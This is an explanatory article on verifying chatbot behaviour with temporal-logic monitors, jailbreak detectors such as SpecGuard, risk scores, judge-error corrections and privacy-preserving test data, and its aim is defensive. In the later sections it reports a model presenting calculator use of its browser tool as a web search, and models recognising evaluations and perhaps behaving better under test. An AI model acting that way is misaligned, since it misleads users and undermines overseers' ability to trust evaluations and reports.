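The bit is true in state V and false in both U and W, so the oracle does not need W, although the tester needed W to find the fault.

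Small changes to the rule can change which conversations break it. If a simpler version required only that the user had given a correct code at some earlier turn, its bit, once true, would never return to false, so the disclosure in c, s, a would pass.

An assistant that refuses everything never breaks the original rule either. A second rule can catch this with the same bit, v, if it requires the assistant to disclose details whenever the user asks for them and v is true.

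### Rules about what must happen later

Some rules require an event that may come much later. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that handles security incidents and must resolve or escalate every ticket before it finishes. A ticket that is still open halfway through the work isn't a violation yet.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) deals with such cases by giving the monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The account rule also needs the inconclusive verdict, because a monitor can report a violation as soon as it happens but can't rule one out until the conversation ends. For the ticket rule, the tester also has to choose a fair stopping point, since a tester who ends the test too early will blame the agent for a ticket it was about to close.

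### Facts and logic

Every oracle of this kind has two layers. The first, usually a language model or a classifier, turns messages into true-or-false facts such as c, s and d. The second, the monitor, applies the rule to those facts. Only the monitor is guaranteed to do its step correctly, so the verdict can be wrong if the first layer gets a fact wrong.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division to check whether a chatbot's statement still rests on claims that nobody has withdrawn. A language model assigns each message to one or more of eight operations, such as observing something or revising an earlier claim. A separate program records which claims depend on which. When somebody withdraws a claim, the program finds every recorded claim that depended on it, and the researchers prove that this search is exact. But if the language model misses a dependency,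 the search can't find it.

A tester can make checking some facts almost mechanical. A program can check a code by comparing digits and can often detect an account switch from the tool log. If each test account has an unusual invented balance, such as $4,318.27, a text search will find most disclosures, though it will miss approximations such as "a little over four thousand dollars".

Rules about tool calls need even less interpretation, because the calls are already structured and no classifier has to infer what the agent is doing. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which applies rules such as "authenticate before accessing data" to an agent's tool calls while the model is still generating them.

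The trace must still contain the events that the rule mentions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded attacks from existing agent-security benchmarks and found that the recordings largely lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state. Without them, the rules did little more than flag risky actions, and keyword rules would have given the same verdicts. Testers who generate their own conversations can avoid this problem by logging the events their rules mention.

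The rule itself can also be wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues used language models to translate users' requests into temporal logic. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote the formulas directly, only 182 of 655 were valid, mostly because it used names that didn't exist. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 493 of 494 were valid. When Haiku instead filled in fixed templates, every formula was valid, but the formulas required exactly the right actions in only 85 of 97 tasks. So even after a program confirms that a formula is well formed, a person has to check that it expresses the intended rule.

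Separating facts from logic seems worth the extra work. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that monitors applying temporal logic to labelled facts detected violations of temporal rules better than language-model baselines.

### SpecGuard

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) applies temporal logic to multi-turn jailbreaks, conversations designed to get around a model's safeguards. It defines 15 facts, of which two summarise the history, six describe the user's message (for example, that it states a harmful objective) and seven describe the reply (for example, that it gives procedural detail or effectively refuses). No single fact is enough to establish a violation.

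The rules are ten forbidden patterns. Four concern a single turn and six concern two consecutive turns. One of the six is

eventually (harmful objective and next (request to continue and substantive help))

This pattern matches if the user states a harmful objective in one turn and asks the target to continue in the next, and the target then gives substantive help without effectively refusing. The operators refer to later turns, but a small state machine can check the pattern as the conversation unfolds. The machine has one state for searching, one for having just seen the first half, and one for a completed match. Single-turn patterns need only two states.

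Patterns this short can't express "since", because any number of turns may separate a switch from the next request. SpecGuard handles longer gaps through its two history facts. For the account rule, this would mean supplying "the user has verified the current account" as a fact. The first layer, which the guarantee doesn't cover, would then have to track verification, whereas the one-bit monitor tracks it in the second layer.

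SpecGuard's first layer extracts evidence with 52 fixed text matchers and doesn't use a language model. It checked 3,639 conversations in about four minutes on an Apple M4 processor.

Li and colleagues tested it on 10,075 conversations from the Chinese and English versions of SafeDialBench and from SafeMTData. They compared it with four guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe messages.

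| Test set | SpecGuard: detected | SpecGuard: false alarms | Highest detection rate of a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |

These are very good results, but the guard models classified each turn separately, while SpecGuard could use the history. So the comparison can't show how SpecGuard would perform against a classifier that reads the whole conversation.

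Most detections didn't need the two-turn patterns. Li and colleagues ran the four single-turn patterns first, then added the six two-turn patterns. These caught 25 more conversations in the Chinese set (about 1% of those SpecGuard should have flagged), 172 in the English set (about 9%) and 184 in SafeMTData (about 11%), with only 20 more false alarms in total. The two-turn patterns are useful, but these benchmarks contain relatively few failures that can be detected only from the order of turns.

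The SafeMTData figure measures something slightly different from the other two because its labels mark attacks, including those the target eventually refused. SafeDialBench's labels mark unsafe replies, so its results are more relevant for counting a target's failures.

Li and colleagues prove that each state machine accepts exactly the traces that match its pattern, and state that the proof doesn't assume error-free extraction of facts. Each alarm comes with a record of the pattern, turns and facts that triggered it, so a human reviewer can go straight to the relevant turns. In a check on 5,000 random traces, all 1,652 records reproduced their alarms. This confirms that the logic runs as intended, but only the detection and false-alarm rates test both layers together.

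### Whether SpecGuard was first

Li and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work defined a multi-turn violation as an explicit temporal property that a machine can check. They also state that nobody had applied runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formal rule, to a language model's conversations.

TemporalGuard contradicts the second claim and probably the first. Cohen and colleagues presented it in 2026 in *Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations*. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) describe its method in *SoK*, a survey covering work up to the end of August. By their account, it treats a conversation as a trace, turns messages into true-or-false propositions and checks them against rules in past-time temporal logic. Nikolaou and colleagues also describe it as enforcing temporal constraints on conversations. Its rules therefore have the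 same general form as the account rule with "since". Neither description covers its accuracy, so they can't be used to compare its detection and false-alarm rates with SpecGuard's.

*RvLLM* (2025) claimed to present the first runtime monitor for language models before TemporalGuard appeared. Its system checks a model's output against rules written by experts in a particular field. Li and colleagues may still be right in their narrower claim that they wrote the first formal set of rules specifically for multi-turn jailbreaks.

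### CivicShield's invariants

An oracle can also be a state machine with invariants, conditions that must hold throughout the conversation. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, and one of the layers is a machine with four invariants:

1. A high risk score sends the conversation to an alert state.
2. The chatbot may disclose information only if the user's trust level is high enough for it.
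3. No route leads from the start to classified content without passing through authentication.
4. Drifting too far from the authorised topic sends the conversation to a state that enforces the boundary.

The third invariant resembles the account rule but has the same weakness as that rule's simpler version. In the conversation c, s, a, the user passes through authentication before the disclosure, so it satisfies the invariant even though the code was for a different account. The second invariant would catch the violation if switching accounts lowered the user's trust level. But in Patil's design, trust depends on how suspicious the user's behaviour looks, and switching accounts is ordinary.

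Patil acknowledges that the machine's inputs come from classifiers and other probabilistic components, and so calls the layer "structured safety monitoring" rather than full formal verification. That description fits SpecGuard equally well.

Much of CivicShield is still a proposal. Patil tested four of the seven layers in simulation, where they detected 72.9% of adversarial scenarios and raised false alarms on 13.8% of harmless ones. They caught every gradually escalating attack. They detected only 47.0% of attacks from an independent benchmark, JailbreakBench, compared with 70.0% of similar scenarios that Patil had written.

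The other layers, including a vote between several models and escalation to a human, are untested designs. Patil also estimates that 0.045% of one type of multi-turn attack would get through, but this figure comes from multiplying assumed bypass rates for four layers, including 5% for the untested human layer.

### Scores that build up over a session

Some harms can't be defined by a single event in the conversation. A user's requests may become slightly more dangerous each time, or individually harmless details may together identify a person. One way to detect such harms is to keep a running risk score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

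*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calculates such a score from three signals: how far the topic has drifted from the user's initial request, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the target is refusing less often. The simplest version, a weighted average of the three, had an AUROC of about 0.60 on the paper's own synthetic benchmark, which is not much better than guessing.

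They then trained a small model on the same kinds of signal. It scored 0.919 on a mix of 972 human-written attacks and ordinary chats, even though it saw no human-written attacks in training. This is encouraging, but the attacks came from one collection and the ordinary chats from another, so the model may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

Two existing guard models that read the whole conversation were both nearly perfect on the synthetic benchmark but differed widely on the human-written attacks. On those attacks, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, better than the researchers' own model, while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. A judge's accuracy on machine-written conversations may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on human-written ones.

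Mishra and colleagues also found a serious flaw in CoSafe, an existing collection of human-written attacks. Every gradual attack in it had three user turns and every direct attack had one, so a program could tell them apart perfectly just by counting turns.

Running scores also need low error rates on individual turns. CivicShield's trust level is one example. Suppose it rises by α after each turn that looks harmless and falls by β after each one that looks suspicious. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of an honest user's turns, the average change per turn is

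α(1 − f) − βf

which is positive only if f < α/(α + β). Patil deliberately makes β much larger than α so that attackers lose trust quickly. If β is ten times α, the detector must wrongly flag fewer than one turn in eleven, or honest users will also drift towards zero trust.

A score doesn't suit the account rule, because the conversation c, s, a stays on topic without escalating, and a legitimate disclosure adds as much sensitive information as a forbidden one. Scores suit gradual harms better, but the tester must decide how much risk counts as a failure. *One Turn Too Late* offers a more definite criterion. Its monitor, TurnGate, looks for the earliest turn at which the next reply, combined with earlier ones, would give the user enough help to cause harm. The accompanying dataset marks that turn in each attack, so testers can check whether an alarm came too early or too late.

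### What an imperfect judge does to the count

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the target really fails in 2% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. In 10,000 conversations, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
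| No failure | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The tester would report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) would be real. Running more conversations would only narrow the 95% confidence interval (already about 6.2% to 7.2%) around 6.7%.

SpecGuard's alarms would also be less reliable if violations were rare. More than half of the English SafeDialBench conversations contain a violation, so about 92% of its alarms there are correct. If only 2% of conversations contained a violation and its error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its alarms would be correct. With its lower false-alarm rate on the Chinese set, the figure would be 42%.

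The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between targets. Suppose two targets each fail in 2% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of the failures in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first target's good conversations but only 2% of the second's, perhaps because the second words its refusals more clearly, the reported failure rates would be 6.7% and about 3.8%, and the second target would look much safer.

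### Correcting the estimate

The most direct remedy is for people to read every flagged conversation. If they judge correctly, they will confirm 180 of the 670 flagged conversations as failures, which is 1.8% of all conversations. To look for the 20 missed failures, they also need to read a random sample of the conversations that passed.

Finding rare misses takes a lot of reading. A sample of 300 passed conversations has slightly more than an even chance of containing none of the 20 misses. If the reviewers find none, up to about 1.2% of the passed conversations may still be failures (the upper limit of a 95% interval), and the total failure rate could be as high as 2.9%. The estimate is still far better than 6.7%, and the reviewers have read fewer than a thousand conversations instead of ten thousand.

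The tester can also correct the reported rate with a formula. Let p be the true failure rate, h the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of other conversations it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

r = h × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (h − f)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer.

The formula works only if the tester knows h and f accurately. Suppose the tester believes f is 5% but it is actually 6%. The judge then flags about 7.7% of conversations, and the corrected estimate is 3.2%. If f is actually 4%, the corrected estimate is 0.8%. To measure f to within one percentage point, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 1,800 conversations that contain no failure. When failures are this rare, reading the flagged conversations is usually a better use of their time.

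The formula is more useful when failures are common or when there are too many flags to read. But h and f must be estimated from conversations like those in the test, with the same target. The drop in Llama Guard 3's score on human-written attacks shows how risky it is to assume that a judge's accuracy on one collection will hold on another.

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, but NIST's pilot showed that people can't always reach one. Two people should therefore assess each audited conversation independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and the tester should report unresolved cases separately. If many remain unresolved, the rule probably needs rewriting.

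## Testing without personal user data

State-machine testing is attractive partly because it seems to let testers work without real users' conversations. A company that runs a chatbot already has many of these, and they would show a tester what users ask for, how they word it and in what order, without a simulated user. But they are also full of personal details about users and other people, and anyone who reads them takes on legal duties and could do real harm by leaking them.

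### What chat logs reveal

People describe their symptoms to chatbots to get medical advice and paste in whole emails to get help with a reply. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students did ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising text, using material that contained names, home addresses and other sensitive details. The instructions encouraged them to treat the material as real. Without a privacy warning on the screen, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the experiment illustrates how a log can fill up with personal details that nobody consciously decided to share, including details about people who never used the chatbot.

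A model may still be able to infer personal information from a conversation with names, phone numbers and addresses deleted. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can infer from the conversation itself. They generated 240 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 played someone seeking emotional support and GPT-5.4 played a general-purpose chatbot. Each simulated user had a profile from a US health survey and instructions to keep personal information private by default. The chatbot couldn't see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes of the user, including age, occupation and mental-health history.

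On average, its first guess was right for 6.9 of the 21 attributes. Three guesses per attribute raised the average to 8.5, although one attribute had only three possible values. In the most revealing conversation, three guesses were enough for 15 attributes, which describe a 43-year-old married mother of one who treats patients in a hospital and has anxiety and depression. A colleague might well recognise her from these attributes, even though they don't include her name.

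Simulated users may reveal their profiles more readily than real people do. Still, Wang and colleagues seem right to conclude that removing identifiers doesn't make such a conversation private, because the conversation is often about the revealing details.

Records of an assistant's tool calls can also reveal personal information about users. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models tried to infer the attributes of 1,000 synthetic users from tool calls alone. They were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when guessing without them. Most of the evidence came from the information the assistant sent to its tools and the results it got back. The models recovered specific identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts.

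A trace written as dialogue acts leaves out that information, so it should reveal much less than a transcript, but it can still identify a customer. If only one customer has ever switched accounts four times in a conversation, anyone who knows about the switches can find her trace and read what else she did.

### What the GDPR says

The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

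According to Recital 26, in the law's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, such as singling them out, given the cost, time and technology available. The answer can change as technology improves. A log that seemed safe in 2016 may not be safe now that a language model can read all of it and draw inferences.

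Replacing a name with a customer number makes data pseudonymous, and the GDPR still treats it as personal if someone could use additional information to link the data back to the person. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, but a chat log with the names deleted is anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out who the users were.

Two principles in Article 5 affect testing. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. A customer who asks for a balance isn't doing so to help test the assistant, so the company has to consider whether testing is compatible with the original purpose. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The European Commission advises organisations to process personal data only where they can't reasonably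 do the job another way, and to use anonymous data where possible. A tester who could find the same fault with invented conversations therefore has a weak case for reading real ones.

These rules may change. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), it would keep the definition of personal data but add an article on pseudonymised data. The same log could then be personal data for the company that holds it but not for an independent tester with no realistic way to identify anyone. The firm notes that this reflects an existing ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on reports by the privacy group noyb, presents the change as narrowing the definition so that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the law's scope. The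 European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, so the change is not law.

### Where personal data can return

None of the five steps in state-machine testing requires personal data from real customers. The tester writes the account model from the rule and a guess about what might go wrong after a switch. The tester can instead learn the model, and AgentEval shows that a program can explore the target through its own conversations. Choosing paths requires only the model. A simulated user then writes the messages, using an invented code, and the oracle reads the resulting traces.

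Testing without personal user data works for finding faults, but only partly for estimating how often they occur in ordinary use. The failure rate after c, s, a (give the code, switch accounts, ask for details) depends only on the assistant, but the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often customers take that path, and that information needs a separate source.

Personal data can also return earlier if the tester takes shortcuts. There are four main routes:

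| Route | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | The tester counts customers' account switches in the logs | Limit each person's contribution and add noise to the counts |
| Personas and example messages | A simulated user copies a real patient's history | Build personas from published statistics and write examples from scratch |
| Text memorised by the generating model | The simulated user gives a real person's phone number | Accept only invented details from a fixed list |
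| Records behind the target | The test account belongs to a real customer | Fill a test database with invented customers |

### Adding noise to the counts

Suppose a bank wants realistic probabilities for the account example. It counts how often customers chose each of the three acts in each of the three live states, which gives nine counts. Publishing the exact counts can expose a customer. If the count for a rare transition falls from 1 to 0 just after a customer has her records deleted, an observer can tell what she did.

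Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Let D and D′ be two versions of the log, identical except that one includes a particular customer's conversations and the other doesn't. A publishing procedure M is differentially private at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the customer's data as without it. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that she was in the log could become at most 73% sure.

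The bank can achieve this in two steps:

1. Keep at most 10 transitions per customer, across all of that customer's conversations, and discard the rest.
2. Add a separate random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale b = 10/ε = 10. This distribution peaks at zero, and its density at x is e^(−|x|/b) / 2b.

Removing one customer now changes the nine counts by at most 10 in total. Shifting a Laplace distribution with scale b by a distance d changes its density by a factor of at most e^(d/b). With b = 10, multiplying these factors over all nine counts gives at most e^(10/10) = e, which is the guarantee for ε = 1.

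The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14, and lies between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time:

| True count | Published count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 to 1,030 |
| 100 | 70 to 130 |
| 5 | −25 to 35 |

A count of 1,000 is published with an error of about 3% at most, but a count of 5 becomes unreliable. The published figure will be zero or less about 30% of the time, and a transition that nobody took has the same chance of being published as 5 or more. If the bank replaces negative numbers with zero, unused transitions will have an average published count of 5, which could badly distort a large model with many rare transitions.

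Rare paths are often the dangerous ones, so this loss matters. But the noise affects only the estimate of how often customers take a path, not the tester's measurement of how often the assistant fails on it. Even a very noisy count puts an upper limit on how often customers take the path. If the published count for a transition is 12, the true count is below about 35 with 95% confidence, or fewer than one turn in 2,800 in a log of 100,000 turns.

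A larger log also helps, because the noise stays the same size. With a hundred times as many customers, a count of 5 would become roughly 500, which would be clear despite the noise.

The bank has to fix the list of transitions before looking at the log and add noise to zero counts too. Otherwise, a transition's presence in the table shows that somebody took it. The list can come from a hand-written state machine, but not from a graph mined from customers' conversations. Repeated publication also weakens the privacy guarantee. Twelve monthly tables at ε = 1 give only ε = 12 for a customer who appears in all of them.

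Publishing ordinary statistics, as Tannenbaum did for his private collection of conversations, keeps the transcripts private but does not provide the guarantee of differential privacy. Differential privacy protects customers from people who read the published counts, but the bank must still process the original log to produce them, and the GDPR applies to that processing.

### Personas and example messages

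A synthetic conversation can still describe a real person. Wang and colleagues took their profiles from individual survey records, so the 43-year-old hospital worker presumably has a real counterpart with the same age, job and diagnoses.

Duan and colleagues avoided this by generating profiles instead of collecting them from real people. They generated a large pool of candidates, used a language model to remove inconsistent ones, and weighted the rest to match published statistics from bodies such as the World Bank and UNESCO, using a method called iterative proportional fitting. If half the candidates are under 40 but the official share is 60%, each candidate under 40 gets a weight of 1.2 and everyone else gets 0.8. Adjusting the weights for the next statistic slightly disturbs the first, so the program repeats the adjustments until the weights fit all the statistics.

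A profile might still resemble a real person by coincidence. A bigger weakness is that the profiles may be unrealistic, because the method matches only the statistics it uses. Duan and colleagues used 25 sets of statistics, and a combination of traits that none of those sets covers could be far too common or too rare among the profiles.

Example messages are harder to replace, because the way real customers write is exactly what the tester wants. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, use private texts as starting points for synthetic ones:

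1. Mask obvious identifiers in the private text.
2. Have a language model write several more abstract versions.
3. Score each version by its similarity to the original, add random noise to the scores, and keep the version with the highest result.
4. Have a general-purpose language model write variations of that version, then further variations of those.
5. Discard results that are too close to the originals or look memorised, and mask identifiers again.

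The method was tested on medical abstracts and on Reddit posts about financial hardship. Attacks that try to tell whether a particular text was among the originals did about as well as guessing. The synthetic text was also useful for training. A small language model trained on synthetic Reddit posts from GPT-4o-mini reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for an existing method. With GPT-3.5 the lead was much smaller, at 34.0% to 31.7%, but both comparisons were run without the privacy noise.

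The formal guarantee covers only the third step, the choice among versions. All the versions come from the same private text, so if every one mentions a rare illness, random selection won't hide it. For the 8,948 Reddit posts used for training, the paper's formula also gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 at ε = 1, while the scores range only from 0 to 1, so the choice would be almost random. In practice, privacy depends mainly on the rewriting and filtering, which have done well against the attacks tried so far but have no formal guarantee.

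Ma and Rajtmajer didn't test their method on chat logs, where an identifying detail may be spread over several turns. Writing the example messages from scratch is safer for a state-machine test, but the tester may miss some of the unusual wordings that real customers use.

### Memorised text and real records

Even a simulated user with an invented persona can produce real personal details, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Nezhad and colleagues mention Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot accused of leaking addresses and bank accounts from the private messages used to train it.

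A tester usually can't search a commercial model's training data for matches, but can give the simulated user a list of invented names, numbers and addresses and reject any message that contains others. The checker that compares each message with the planned act can also do this. The checker can't stop the target from revealing a real person's details in a reply, so the tester should scan the finished traces before sharing them.

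The last route is the simplest to close. If the target uses a live database, a test can record a real customer's balance in the trace or change that customer's address. Running the test on a separate database of invented customers prevents both.

### How synthetic conversations differ from real ones

Wang and colleagues also compared their 240 synthetic conversations with HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. On average, GPT-5.4 found evidence for 9.03 of the 21 attributes in each synthetic conversation and 9.11 in each real one (p = 0.85).

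The attributes themselves were very different. Disclosure rates differed significantly for 17 of the 21, and these are some of the largest gaps:

| Attribute | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Current or past mental-health condition | 98% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

The simulated users talked more about their symptoms, while the real clients more often let slip ordinary facts about their lives. These differences cancelled out in the average, so a tester who checked only that figure would have thought the simulation very realistic.

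The simulated users were also much steadier emotionally. Wang and colleagues scored the words in each turn for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, and the real clients' scores varied far more over the conversation on all three. For intensity, the effect size means that a randomly chosen real conversation would be more variable than a randomly chosen synthetic one about 96% of the time.

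Part of this gap may come from the measurement. The synthetic messages were longer on average, and averages over more words vary less. The real transcripts also come from counselling sessions, and people may behave differently with a chatbot. But the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

OpenAI found that real conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the rules it sets for its models' behaviour. This suggests that tests in which the user's mood stays steady could miss some failures, though it doesn't show that upset users make a model fail, because the bad replies may have caused the bad mood. A tester can add the user's mood to the dialogue state and plan paths in which the mood suddenly changes.

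### Testing on real traffic

OpenAI also tests new models on real conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the measurements on the new model's own traffic to check their predictions.

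The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats and business accounts. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and the researchers published only aggregate results. These precautions are sensible, but the inference experiment suggests that some of the remaining text could still identify a person.

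Real traffic can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its automated audit would have found this "calculator hacking" before release. A tester using a state machine would probably have missed it, because testers have to think of a behaviour before they can write a rule against it.

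Real conversations also look less like tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. The traditional evaluations OpenAI names are SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench, so we can't tell how often a model would recognise a well-made simulated user.

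Real traffic also provides realistic frequencies. The simulation typically predicted rates within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. For behaviours whose rates changed substantially, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests. Those tests consist of difficult prompts selected from real traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how well invented conversations would have done.

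Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with a simple baseline that assumed no change from the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved.

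Making simulated tools more realistic can bring in more real data, unlike filling a test database with invented customers. In a separate experiment with coding agents, OpenAI used 120,000 records of its own employees' work and had a language model imitate the tools. At first, a second model could easily tell the imitation from the real thing. The second model barely did better than chance once the imitator had the original record, the code repository from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to outside sources.

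Deployment simulation is poorly suited to rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000, and still considers red-teaming necessary. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't measure how often a whole conversation with the new model would contain a failure. With the account assistant, it would test a request after a switch only as often as customers made one.

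Outside testers can't normally get this traffic, but some users have agreed to share their conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran deployment simulation on about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the predicted failure rates were within roughly a factor of three of those in OpenAI's private traffic. Even though the conversations were old, they triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in the private traffic. Predictions were far worse for failures involving agents and tools, which WildChat hardly covers.

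Public conversations are a good source of realistic wording for testers without access to private logs. Using them still raises a privacy problem, since a user can't consent on behalf of a friend or colleague mentioned in the chat. They also provide little material for multi-turn tests, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and even the sequence c, s, a needs three messages.
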